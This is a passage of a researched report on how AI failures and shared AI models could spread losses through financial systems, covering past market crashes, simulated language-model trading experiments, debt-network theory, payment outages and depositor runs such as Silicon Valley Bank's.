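Both regulators wrote only that the sales "coincided" with the fall, which leaves open how much of it Citigroup caused directly and how much came from others who sold or stopped buying. The $1.4 billion in sales is small next to the value of the shares in the index, so other firms' reactions probably contributed a good deal, though establishing how much would require trading records for all those firms.

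### What turned single sales into general falls

In all three cases, few buyers were available. On 6 May 2010, buyers had become scarce before the large sale began. In August 2007, market makers appear to have withdrawn partway through the week. Citigroup's error happened on a public holiday in Britain, so the London market was closed and many traders were presumably away.

Who lost money depended on who shared the seller's positions. In 2007 the losses fell almost entirely on funds with similar portfolios, and other investors hardly noticed until the Thursday. The seller's purchases and sales would have nearly balanced, like Knight Capital's in 2012, which protected the general level of prices but not funds with the same long and short positions. In 2010 and 2022 most of the trading was in one direction and covered a whole index, so almost anyone who owned shares lost money for a while.

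Automatic responses gave people little time to think. In 2010, small investors' standing orders to sell went through at prices the investors would have refused. The funds of 2007 had adopted their rules for cutting losses long before, and each rule made sense for a fund losing money alone. Human traders can set off the same process, but automation speeds it up, which can matter a great deal when buyers need an hour to raise money or gain the confidence to buy.

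In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Jon Danielsson (2026) argues more generally that the state of the financial system matters more than the size of the shock. The idea comes from a 2016 article on cyberattacks by Danielsson, Fouche and Macrae. A bank might absorb an attack on a calm day as a costly nuisance. The same attack on 1 October 2008, two weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, would have come when bank staff and officials were already fully occupied and every firm was short of cash. Danielsson adds that each attack a bank survives makes the next one look manageable, even though the bank has only learned how it copes on calm days. A patient attacker can also wait for a bad day, since anyone can observe how volatile prices are and how much banks pay to borrow.

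The threshold example partly supports this. A 5 per cent fall grew to 5.5 per cent when buyers were plentiful and to 15 per cent when they were scarce. But a 4 per cent fall set off no sales in either market, so the size of the initial fall also matters. Citigroup's error happened on a quiet holiday, outside any crisis, and prices recovered almost at once. Scarce buyers may be enough to cause a sharp fall, but a lasting one probably also requires firms that are short of money, as some were in 2007.

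In Danielsson's argument about AI, banks try to make a profit on most days but try to survive when a crisis seems near. Each bank then has to decide whether to sell at once or hold on. Holding on is better if the trouble will pass, and an AI system that predicts this will steady the market by holding or even buying. But if other firms are about to sell, the safest choice is to sell before them. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

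AI systems could decide whether to sell within minutes. Systems built on the same few models are more likely to make the same choice, and if everyone sells, nobody is left to buy. A prediction that central banks will respond too slowly would strengthen the case for selling early. A model can therefore make a crisis worse by serving its own bank well. Danielsson infers all this from how banks behave and how models learn, and offers no measurements of AI systems in a real crisis.

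### Seven language models and one simulated share

The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Ross, So and colleagues (2026) at MIT and Harvard. The team first tested whether language models trade alike for reasons other than good judgement. They gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market, which varied in the gap between the share's price and its true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered five times per description, and the team averaged its answers.

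If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, any sensible trader will buy it, so it is harmless if all the models do. Ross and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each model's trading was explained by the gap between price and value, and removed that part. The remainder was the model's response to everything else. They then calculated how strongly the remainders coincided for each of the 21 pairs of models.

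Pairs of more capable models were more alike. Ross and colleagues measured capability with two general tests unrelated to finance, one based on people's votes between pairs of answers and the other on exam questions. The first measure accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in similarity between pairs, and the second for 58 per cent, when each was combined with whether the two models shared a developer. Sharing a developer made no statistically significant difference on its own. Averaging any number of the models could not reduce the variance of the remainders below about half that of a single model. The variance formula for lenders' errors has the same kind of floor.

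The 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect nearly a third of the data, and the result is less certain than one based on 21 separate observations. The finding about developers is weaker still. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four developers, although the experiment used seven. Any seven of those eight include just three pairs from the same developer, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Ross and colleagues go too far when they conclude that buying from more developers does not address the main cause. Kim and colleagues, who compared far more models, found that sharing a developer did make models' mistakes more alike.

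In the second experiment, Ross and colleagues put language models into a simulated market with one share. The share's true value began at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. In each run, copies of one model traded alongside simple programs that bought and sold at random. For all three models they tried, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more of the random traders with copies of the model. Similar behaviour was useful here because all the copies had accurate information and pushed the price towards the true value.

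The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to every agent's instructions in every round. When the comments were vague and pointed in different directions, the models still priced the share better than the random traders did. In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told the agents to use a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120, an agent that believed the comments would have valued the share at about 92 to 96. With the price near 100, it sold when it should have bought. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

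| Model | General capability score (people's votes) | Average pricing error with accurate information | Orders in the right direction with misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1330 | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1378 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1467 | 2.10 | 42% |

With vague comments, all three models had traded in the right direction every time. The paper calls the Gemini model Flash Lite in one experiment and Flash in the other, so the last column may describe a slightly different version. The most capable model did worst in both tests, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Ross and colleagues attribute the differences in the first test to how boldly each model traded. Sonnet placed the smallest orders for a given gap, so it corrected the price more slowly.

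These figures probably overstate what would happen in a real market. The only other traders acted at random, so no experienced investor could notice that the share had become cheap and buy it. Real traders also rarely receive eight comments that all repeat the same falsehood. Ross and colleagues ran the test with misleading comments only three times for each combination, and the test with accurate information five times. They note that real markets have many related assets and traders who adapt, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

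The two experiments are also less closely connected than the paper's title implies. The first found that capable models respond alike, but the large errors in the second came from giving every agent the same false information. Because each simulated market contained copies of a single model, the second experiment could not test whether a mixture of models would have done better. The paper's mathematics suggests that a mixture would help only a little, because misleading comments that reach every agent affect all of them, regardless of who built them. Banks that choose different models but subscribe to the same news service could therefore still make the same mistake at the same time.

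The same mechanism can arise outside the stock market. Ross and colleagues sketch a version for health insurance, in which hospitals use AI to claim as much as the billing rules allow and insurers use AI to refuse as much as they can. If the insurers' models reacted the same way to certain phrases in patients' records, they could all begin to refuse the same kinds of claim. The paper includes no data on this.

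### Do language models follow the crowd?

In a Federal Reserve experiment, language models herded less than people. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), by Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of people. Each trader in these studies receives a private hint about what an asset is worth and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the hint and copies the others is herding. The models relied mainly on their own hints, so Hansen and Lee think that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. However, the models could be made to herd by instructing them to maximise profit.

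The results don't conflict, because the experiments measured different things. Hansen and Lee tested whether models copy other traders, while Ross and colleagues tested whether models make the same choice without consulting one another. Ten analysts who have read the same wrong report can all give the same wrong answer even if none of them copied another.

Relying on their own information protects models in the first experiment, where each trader has a different hint, because their decisions stay varied and their mistakes tend to cancel out. The same habit could harm them in the second experiment, because all the traders have the same information and relying on it makes them act together. A model that gave more weight to the market might have taken into account the mismatch between the price and the comments it had received.

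Which result matters more for real markets depends on how much information AI traders have in common. Company accounts, news reports and central bank announcements reach everyone at once, while a bank's knowledge of its customers' orders is private. An experiment could vary the proportion of shared information to find when agents begin to move prices together. It would also need several different models and some human traders in the same market.

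### No documented case in 2025 or 2026

No regulator or researcher appears to have publicly traced a market disruption in 2025 or 2026 to AI trading. Danielsson's slides from August 2026 name only the crash of October 1987 and the events of August 2007 as examples of automated selling. The British survey of 2026 found that few firms let AI agents execute trades, which may partly explain the lack of recent cases. But some firms trade with older kinds of machine learning, which the survey's figures on agents do not cover, and people may act on a language model's advice while placing the orders themselves.

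The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none has happened. American regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of a crash that lasted about half an hour, and the British notices on Citigroup appeared two years after the error. Researchers studying August 2007 still have only simulations and trading data. Tracing a fall in prices to a shared AI model would be harder than explaining any of these events. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used list the account, price, size and time, to the second, of each trade. If a hundred accounts had sold on the advice of the same model, those records would show a hundred separate sales but not the model behind them.

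## Payments and debts between firms

Debts can spread harm between firms that share no AI model, supplier or investments. A firm may miss a payment because it has lost the money, as when a bank's lending model approves people who cannot repay. Or it may have the money but cannot send it because its systems are down, as with JPMorgan Chase's delayed payments in November 2026.

When a bank has lost the money it owes, its creditor takes a permanent loss and needs enough capital to survive it. If only the bank's systems are down, the creditor will be paid eventually and just needs enough cash to make its own payments in the meantime. A central bank can lend a sound bank that cash for a few days at little risk, but a loan does not replace lost capital. A delay can still turn into a loss if the creditor has to sell assets cheaply to raise cash, or if the bank that owes the money has lost its records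 of the debt.

### How a shortfall passes along a chain

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out who pays what when some firms cannot pay in full. Their rule has three conditions:

- A firm never pays out more than it has.
- Its owners get nothing until it has paid its creditors in full.
- If it cannot pay in full, every creditor receives the same fraction of what it is owed.

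Suppose A owes B $100 million, B owes C $80 million, and an AI failure leaves A able to pay only $60 million. If B has $10 million of other assets, it can pay C only $70 million, so C loses $10 million and B's owners are left with nothing. If B has $30 million of other assets, it has $90 million in all, so it pays C in full and keeps $10 million. C loses nothing and may never learn that A couldn't pay its debt in full.

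B loses $40 million either way. With $10 million of other assets, it would have had $30 million left over in a normal year, so it absorbs $30 million of the loss and passes on the other $10 million. With $30 million of other assets, it would have had $50 million left over, so it absorbs the whole loss. A loss therefore shrinks at each firm that would have had money left over, unless something else adds to it.

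The third condition matters when B has several creditors. If B had $70 million and owed $80 million to C and $20 million to D, it would pay 70 per cent of each debt, so C would get $56 million and D $14 million.

Debts between firms often form loops, so what one firm can pay depends on what the others pay. Eisenberg and Noe proved that at least one consistent set of payments always exists and gave a procedure for finding it. The procedure starts with every firm paying in full and identifies the firms that still could not meet their debts. It then reduces those firms' payments to what they can afford and checks every firm again, stopping when no new firm defaults.

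The table shows a four-firm example, with amounts scaled up to millions of dollars. It comes from a 1999 draft of the paper that Bleicher (2010), in *Meeting with Bloomberg LP*, attached to a memorandum for the SEC's files.

| Firm | Own cash | Owes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20m | $100m to firm 2 | $20m |
| 2 | $30m | $120m to firm 3 | $95m |
| 3 | $10m | $20m to firm 4 | $20m |
| 4 | $40m | $60m to firm 2, $20m to firm 3 | $60m |

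Firms 1 and 4 would default even if everyone else paid. Firm 1 has $20 million towards a debt of $100 million. Firm 4 has $60 million, including $20 million from firm 3, towards a debt of $80 million. Firm 2 would have $190 million if the others paid in full, far more than it owes. But it receives only $20 million from firm 1 and $45 million from firm 4. With its own cash, it has $95 million, so it defaults in the second round. Firm 3 can still pay. The procedure therefore separates firms 1 and 4, which would have failed anyway, from firm 2, which failed because they did.

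The draft also describes two firms that owe each other $1 and have no cash. Two outcomes are consistent: both firms pay in full, or neither pays anything. If either firm had one cent of its own, the only consistent outcome would be for both to pay in full. Real payments can get stuck similarly when each bank waits for the other to pay first, even though nobody has lost any money.

### Many links or few

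A bank's failure does less damage to each creditor if it owes money to nine banks than if it owes everything to one. Allen and Gale made this point in 2000 with a model of four banks. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016) reviews the model and later work. If each bank in the model has claims on the other three, they can share a cash shortage and cover it with easily sold assets. If each has a claim on only one neighbour, that neighbour bears the whole shortage. It may have to cash in long-term investments at a loss and then be unable to pay the next bank.

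Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi showed in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015) that the advantage of dense links depends on the size of the loss. Suppose ten banks each have a cushion of $10 million, and one of them loses more than its cushion. It pays its depositors first, so the banks that lent to it bear the shortfall. The table shows how many other banks fail under three patterns of debt.

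| Shortfall at the first bank | Each bank owes one neighbour, in a ring | Each bank owes all the others equally | Two separate groups of five, each fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 million | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $65 million | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| $95 million | 9 | 9 | 4 |

In the ring, the first creditor absorbs $10 million of a $35 million shortfall and passes on $25 million, the next passes on $15 million, and so on. When every bank owes all the others, each of the other nine loses about $4 million and survives. They also survive a shortfall of $65 million, but their cushions total $90 million, so a shortfall of $95 million makes them all fail. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this sudden change to a phase transition, such as water turning to ice. Splitting the banks into two groups makes the outcome of the $65 million shortfall worse, because fewer banks share the loss, but it protects five banks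 from the $95 million shortfall.

For smaller losses, the ring is "the most fragile of all configurations", according to *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2013), a summary of Acemoglu's work from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. For large losses, the ring does as badly as the fully linked network.

A shared AI model can lower the size of loss at which dense links become dangerous. In the earlier example, eleven banks rented the same lending model, and each lost $300 million of its $500 million cushion. Before that loss, ten of the banks could have absorbed a $3 billion shortfall at the eleventh by losing $300 million each. Afterwards each had only $200 million left, so the same shortfall would have caused all ten to fail.

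### Why debts alone seldom bring down many banks

The ten-bank example exaggerates the danger by assuming that only other banks bear the shortfall. Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, object to this assumption in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. In practice, households and companies outside the financial system hold much of a bank's debt, so they bear part of the loss.

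Glasserman and Young used this to calculate a limit on the damage. Let w be a bank's net worth, c the value of its assets outside the financial system, such as mortgages, and β the share of its debts that it owes to other financial firms. If the bank loses an amount X that is larger than w, its creditors are short by X − w. Other financial firms bear a share β of that. The bank cannot lose more than c, so the most it can pass to them is:

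β(c − w)

If a group of other banks has a combined net worth above this amount, the first bank's failure cannot bring them all down through unpaid debts, whatever the pattern of debts between them.

Glasserman and Young applied the formula to the 50 largest banks in the European stress tests of 2011. On average, these banks had outside assets worth 24.9 times their net worth and owed 14.9 per cent of their debts to other financial firms. Even if a typical bank lost all its outside assets, it could not bring down a group whose combined net worth was more than 3.2 times its own.

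Smaller losses do much less damage to other financial firms. A bank with those average ratios and a net worth of $10 billion would have $249 billion of outside assets. If a faulty lending model cost it a tenth of those assets, or $24.9 billion, the bank would fail and leave its creditors $14.9 billion short. Other financial firms would bear only about $2.2 billion of that shortfall. The rest would fall on depositors, deposit insurers and other creditors outside the financial system.

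The formula is also useful because it doesn't require a complete record of who owes what to whom, which regulators rarely have. For this reason, Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used Glasserman and Young's approach to estimate an upper limit on such losses across the American financial system.

Glasserman and Young then compared the chance that one bank's failure to pay its debts brings down others with the chance that the same banks all fail from their own separate losses. If all the banks have equal outside assets, separate losses are at least as likely to be the cause for many common distributions of losses, whatever the pattern of debts. Among real European banks, which differ in size, one of the five largest was less likely to bring down two others than all three were to fail from their own losses, unless the two others were near the bottom of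 the top 50. Unpaid debts can be the more likely cause if enormous losses at a single bank are relatively common.

It also assumes that the banks' own losses are independent, which makes simultaneous failures look rarer than they are. Banks that use the same lending model would be an extreme case of dependent losses, since one fault in the model could cause losses at all of them. If two such banks also owe each other money, the shared model is probably a greater danger than the debts between them.

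Losses therefore spread widely only if something adds to them along the way. Legal fees and delays in bankruptcy add to losses, but Glasserman and Young found that these costs would have to be quite large to matter much. Fire sales can add more, and so can lenders who cut off credit to all borrowers because they don't know which ones are safe.

Glasserman and Young emphasize falling confidence in a firm's ability to pay. Suppose A's $100 million debt to B is not due until next year, but investors now expect A to pay only $60 million. If B values its assets at market prices, it must record a $40 million loss now, even though A has not missed a payment. B may then look unable to pay C, which lowers the value of B's debt as well. Glasserman and Young cite an estimate by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, that about two-thirds of the losses attributed to counterparty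 credit risk in 2007–09 came from such falls in value and the rest from actual defaults. A bank that discovers a fault in its lending model could cause similar doubts for months, because nobody would know how many of its loans were bad.

In their 2016 survey, Glasserman and Young describe the crisis at the American insurer AIG as the event of 2008 that came closest to a cascade of defaults. AIG had guaranteed several large banks against losses on pools of assets that included risky mortgages. As those assets lost value, the banks demanded cash from AIG as security, often before the losses were large enough for the guarantees to pay out. AIG could not raise the cash, and the US government provided it. An official inquiry concluded that AIG's collapse could have brought down the banks it owed, but nobody can test that conclusion because the government rescued AIG. The government did not rescue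 Lehman Brothers, which failed that September, and the aftermath looked more like a run by frightened lenders than a chain of unpaid debts.

### A large bank that cannot send payments

In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) studied the other kind of missed payment, in which the bank still has its money. They used records of every payment between institutions on Fedwire in 2018 and each bank's end-of-day reserves at the Federal Reserve. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day, and the five most active banks sent nearly half of it.

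Eisenbach and colleagues simulated a cyberattack that stopped one of those five banks from sending payments for a whole day. The bank could still receive money, because Fedwire credits its account as soon as the sender's request arrives, and so cash built up there. Assuming all other banks made the payments they actually made that day, the researchers then calculated how much each would have had left in the evening.

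A bank counted as impaired if its reserves ended the day more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days. On average, the attack impaired 6 per cent of institutions, but these held 38 per cent of all bank assets, not counting the attacked bank. The share of assets is much higher because the largest banks mostly pay one another.

An impaired bank may still be solvent and have cash. A bank that usually holds $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $500 million, would count as impaired at $8.9 billion. Eisenbach and colleagues chose this measure because they could not see how much cash each bank needed. They also calculated what would happen if the missing payments never arrived, for instance because the attack had destroyed the attacked bank's records. For 95 per cent of the impaired banks, the missing money came to no more than 37 per cent of their core capital,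 so most could have survived the loss.

In another version, banks respond by hoarding cash. Each bank tracks how much more it has paid out than received that day. If the gap exceeds its largest in 2018, the bank stops paying until the next day. Its creditors then run short and may stop too. Because payments are heaviest in the afternoon, more banks stop as the day goes on.

Hoarding increased the average share of the system that was impaired by only about 1 per cent. A bank that stops paying protects its own reserves but drains another bank's, so the two effects largely cancel out. However, banks that had not been attacked withheld payments worth about three-quarters of a day's American GDP on average. Fedwire moves more than 30 times daily GDP, so this was only 2 or 3 per cent of the day's payments. The harm would depend on what the payments were for, which the data do not show.

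The simulated banks probably keep paying for longer than real ones would. They stop only when their position is worse than at any time that year, whereas a rumour could make real banks stop much earlier. However, Eisenbach and colleagues note that banks would keep more cash if they knew which bank was in trouble and stopped paying only that one. Quickly naming the affected bank could therefore prevent a good deal of hoarding, although it might also frighten the bank's customers.

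Longer outages are much worse. If the attacked bank still could not pay on the fifth day and nobody changed their behaviour, 37 per cent of institutions would have run out of reserves. Bringing impaired banks back to their thresholds would have taken $1 trillion, up from $122 billion on the first day. The Federal Reserve could lend that much, but doing so would have increased its balance sheet by more than a fifth.

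A bank's size does not fully show how much its failure could harm other banks. Eisenbach and colleagues found that on 23 of the 250 days in the data, the simultaneous failure of some group of American banks with less than $10 billion in assets each would have impaired at least one of the top five. When they included small branches of foreign banks, which often make large payments, the number rose to 180 days. They also simulated an outage at all the large and medium-sized banks that relied on one technology supplier. On average, this impaired banks with 60 per cent of the system's assets, including the supplier's customers.

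Eisenbach and colleagues assumed that an attacked bank could send no payments, so their results are better read as what could happen if every workaround failed. The real attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied, on a technology supplier, did far less harm, partly because none of the very largest banks used that supplier and partly because its customers found slower ways to pay.

None of the scenarios involves AI, but an AI model that screens outgoing payments could produce the same pattern if it stopped working or flagged every payment as fraud. The bank would keep receiving money but send none. It could turn off the screening and accept more fraud for a few hours, an option that a victim of a cyberattack may lack. The simulated attacks did 63 per cent more damage on the worst possible day for the bank than on an average day, and an accidental AI failure is unlikely to fall on that day.

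### A simulated attack on an AI supplier

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, combined shared AI suppliers and debts between banks in one simulation. The simulation has 60 suppliers, 220 banks, about 2,500 links between suppliers and banks, and 1,400 debts between banks. All the data are synthetic, generated by a program from chosen formulas. Leytes warns against reading any figure as a forecast for a real institution.

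Each run begins with an attack on one supplier and repeats four steps every day for about a month:

1. Each compromised supplier has a 10 per cent chance of infecting every other supplier that shares a bank with it. It also has an 18 per cent chance of recovering.
2. Compromised suppliers damage the banks that use them. The damage to each bank runs on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Once a bank's damage reaches 0.4, its counterparties take losses in proportion to what lies between them and to the damage.
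4. A counterparty defaults if its losses exceed 94 per cent of the capital it holds.

| Supplier attacked | Suppliers compromised at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that default | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most critical | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Middle | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Least critical | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Much of this follows from assuming that an attack can spread between suppliers that serve the same bank. The average supplier shares a bank with 41 others, so Leytes calculates that each compromised supplier would infect nearly 23 more before recovering, if none were already infected. Real attacks do not spread between two companies just because they share a customer, and Leytes acknowledges that they spread through shared code and login systems. CrowdStrike's faulty update reached its own customers but did not damage the products those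 customers bought from other suppliers.

The third step matters even more because it turns a technical fault into a bad debt. Suppose a bank with plenty of capital owes $100 million and its fraud screening is working badly, with damage of 0.4. In the simulation, its counterparty immediately loses $22 million. Under Eisenberg and Noe's rule, the counterparty would lose nothing as long as the bank could pay. A bad fraud model could eventually cost a bank enough to make it default, but the simulation skips the stage at which the bank's own capital absorbs those losses. The published procedure also has no step in which a damaged bank recovers. Its "fire-sale" setting only lowers the loss threshold for default by 6 per cent and doesn't simulate any sales or falling prices.

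One result is hard to reconcile with the rules. When Leytes attacked ten minor suppliers at once, only about 27 banks were impaired and the average loss was close to zero. Leytes concludes that the concentration of suppliers matters more than their number. But the largest supplier serves 194 of the 220 banks, so nearly every minor supplier must share a bank with it. Ten compromised suppliers would have about a 65 per cent chance of infecting it on the first day. If they did, the outcome should resemble that of an attack on a major supplier.

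The test of network density fits the earlier theory better. With half as many debts between banks, the loss exceeded in only 5 per cent of runs was 22 per cent lower, and with 50 per cent more debts it was 31 per cent higher. Acemoglu and colleagues' work would predict this for large losses, but the result is not independent evidence, since the simulation rests on similar ideas.

Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells banks software for detecting fraud and money laundering. The paper's warnings about dependence on AI suppliers are unflattering to such a company, but the paper also proposes a tool for monitoring those suppliers, and the company could benefit from demand for monitoring. Leytes tested the tool on data from the same simulator and accepts that this makes it look more accurate than it would be in practice.

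The simulation is most useful for showing what regulators would have to measure. They would need to know which banks use each supplier and for what, how long a bank can work without it, and how much money a fault costs before someone notices. Real figures for that cost could replace the assumption that a damaged bank's counterparties lose money at once.

### Insurers and airlines

Insurers owe one another much less than banks do, but many buy reinsurance, in which another company agrees to pay part of their claims. If an insurer's AI model sets prices too low, its reinsurers may share the loss. Other insurers lose money only if one of those reinsurers also covers them and runs out of capital. A reinsurer is therefore like a bank at the centre of a network, and the risk of losses spreading depends on how many insurers rely on it and how much capital it has to absorb losses.

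Payment delays are less of a problem for insurers. Large claims often take weeks or months to settle, so a one-day outage in a reinsurer's payment system would rarely leave an insurer unable to pay its customers. AIG ran out of cash quickly because it had promised to provide collateral on demand, which put banks at greater risk than other insurers.

Airlines owe each other money for passengers who fly on one another's tickets, but a late payment is unlikely to ground flights. Airlines depend on each other more through shared passengers and airports. If one airline's scheduling system fails, its parked aircraft can occupy gates that others need, and passengers may miss connecting flights on a partner airline. Spare gates and empty seats absorb this disruption much as capital absorbs a loss.

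## How customers, investors, insurers and regulators react

When one bank's AI model fails, customers of other banks have to guess whether their own bank has the same fault, usually without knowing which model it uses. Lenders, insurers and regulators face a similar problem. If any of these groups guesses wrong, a sound firm can lose its customers, its credit or its permission to operate.

### What one failure reveals about other firms

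Suppose a rented lending model ruins bank A. Depositors learn that three of A's ten rivals rent the same model, but not which three. They think each of the other seven has a 2 per cent chance of a serious fault in its own model. The chance that any given rival has a faulty model is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 31 per cent. Depositors can reasonably leave a bank with that risk, even though seven of the ten are probably sound.

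Each bank that proves it uses a different model lowers its own figure but raises the figure for the banks that have not. The first to do so brings its own figure down to 2 per cent, and the figure for each of the remaining nine rises to about 35 per cent, because three of those nine must have the faulty model.

Large depositors may leave a bank even after it has shown that it does not have the problem that caused another bank's AI to fail. Suppose a company would lose $100,000 of its uninsured money if its bank failed, and moving the money costs $100 in staff time. Moving is worthwhile if the chance of failure exceeds 0.1 per cent. The company may also leave a bank it believes to be sound if it expects other customers to withdraw first, since the bank might have to sell assets at a loss to pay them.

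Some failures reveal almost nothing about other firms. Air Canada's chatbot misstated Air Canada's own refund rules, so customers of other airlines had little reason to worry. A failure can even help rivals, because customers who leave the failed firm may switch to them.

### Rivals' share prices after a bankruptcy

Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, measured which of these two forces is stronger by examining how competitors' shares moved when a company announced its bankruptcy. Their main sample was 59 American filings from 1970 to 1989 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. On average, the competitors' combined value fell by 1 per cent.

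The average covers large differences between industries. *Contagion intra-industry effects of bankruptcies* (Perre da Silva, 2020) reports that Lang and Stulz found competitors lost 3.2 per cent in industries with heavy debts and many firms, but gained 2.2 per cent in industries with low debts and only a few large firms.

Debt magnifies shareholders' losses. If a company has $100 million of assets and $80 million of debt, a 1 per cent fall in the value of its assets wipes out 5 per cent of the owners' stake. With only $20 million of debt, the same fall wipes out 1.25 per cent. The number of competitors matters because a few large firms can each pick up more of the failed firm's customers than a hundred small ones could. Lang and Stulz also found that competitors lost more when their shares had usually moved in step with the bankrupt firm's, which suggests that investors were responding to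 a real similarity between the firms.

Jorion and Zhang (2006), in *Good and Bad Credit Contagion*, repeated the test with 272 Chapter 11 filings and 22 under Chapter 7, which closes a company. They used share prices and the prices of credit default swaps, which insure a lender against a borrower's default. Rivals generally suffered after a Chapter 11 filing and benefited after a Chapter 7 filing. A company that reorganises may return with lower costs, while rivals can win the customers of one that closes.

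The strongest contagion followed a sudden jump in the price of insuring a company's debt. Investors often see a bankruptcy coming, so they learn little from the filing. The annual cost of insuring the debt of WorldCom, a telephone company, rose from 1.2 per cent of the amount insured in January 2001 to 20.5 per cent in late April 2002, almost three months before it went bankrupt. Studies of bankruptcies may therefore understate how sharply rivals' shares would react to an AI failure, which is more likely to surprise investors.

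Evidence on airlines is mixed. Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found that surviving airlines' shares rose after a competitor's bankruptcy announcement, while surviving railways' shares fell. But Jindal and Slotegraaf (2023), in *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy*, report that when United Airlines filed for bankruptcy, shares in American, Continental and Delta fell by 6 to 7 per cent, and those in JetBlue and Southwest by 2 to 3 per cent. United was reorganising, and Jorion and Zhang note that it used the process to cut wages and shed pension obligations. Investors may have expected it to stay in the market with lower costs.

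In finance, a rival may also have lent money to the failed firm, so a fall in the rival's shares could reflect an unpaid debt rather than what investors inferred from the failure. Helwege and Zhang (2014), in *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion*, separated the two effects by leaving out rivals that were also creditors. They studied 142 bankruptcies of American financial firms and 149 cases of severe distress between 1980 and 2010. Both debts and inferences lowered other firms' share prices, though neither effect was very large. The inferences had a larger effect on rivals in the same place or line of business. Part of that could come from fire sales, since such firms tend to hold similar assets.

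An earlier version of the study, by Helwege and Zhang (2013), found no significant effect on the industry as a whole, only on these closer rivals. It also explains why governments need to know which channel causes most of the damage. Helping the failed firm's creditors is the most effective response if the main cause is unpaid debts, but help has to reach a much wider group of firms if it is investors' inferences.

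A fall in share prices reflects what investors expect and does not in itself stop a bank from lending, but real costs can follow. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* found that companies paid significantly more for loans in the two years surrounding a rival's bankruptcy, although the increase was smaller in concentrated industries.

### Data breaches and AI incidents

Data breaches resemble AI failures more closely than bankruptcies do, because the affected firm usually survives a breach. Studies disagree about how breaches affect rivals. Jeong, Lee and Lim, in *Information security breaches and IT security investments*, examined 118 breaches from 2010 to 2017 and found that competitors' shares gained. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Economic Consequences of Information Security Incidents*, found that 177 incidents in China lowered the share prices of industry peers.

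The Chinese study may also help explain why results differ. Incidents that people blamed on bad management hurt the affected firm more, but its peers less, than incidents they blamed on technical flaws. This fits the depositors' reasoning above, since other firms may use the same software but don't employ the same careless manager. By the same logic, a faulty rented model should alarm investors in other firms more than an employee who ignored a model's warnings.

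When firms denied responsibility, their own shares fell more and their peers' shares fell less than when they offered something like compensation. The best response for a firm may therefore be worse for its competitors. But firms choose their responses partly based on what went wrong, so the response may not have caused the whole difference.

NC State University's *Study Finds Companies May Be Wise to Share Cybersecurity Efforts* describes an experiment in which some investors thought a breach at one company made its competitors more attractive. On average, though, fear of similar breaches outweighed this effect.

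Direct evidence on AI in finance comes from only five American firms. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found that after an AI incident, the firm's shares lost an average of 21 per cent relative to the return expected given the wider market's movements. The financial industry lost 0.13 per cent over three days. With only five firms, one very large loss could account for much of the 21 per cent average. That average is also remarkably high compared with the studies cited by Jindal and Slotegraaf, in which breached firms lost less than 1 per cent on average.

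The 0.13 per cent is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. ThinkAdvisor reported that an index of American bank shares fell by as much as 6 per cent on 27 February 2026. Investors were worried about bad loans and competition from new AI products, although no bank's AI had failed. Any small effect of an AI incident that day would have been impossible to see.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

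Depositors can damage a firm much faster than shareholders can. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and asked for another $100 billion on Friday, which together made up about 85 per cent of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning.

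By comparison, customers of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, withdrew about $17 billion over ten days in 2008. SVB's customers could move money from their phones, and many knew one another or had the same investors, who told them to withdraw their money. About 94 per cent of SVB's deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so nearly everyone with a large account had a reason to withdraw quickly.

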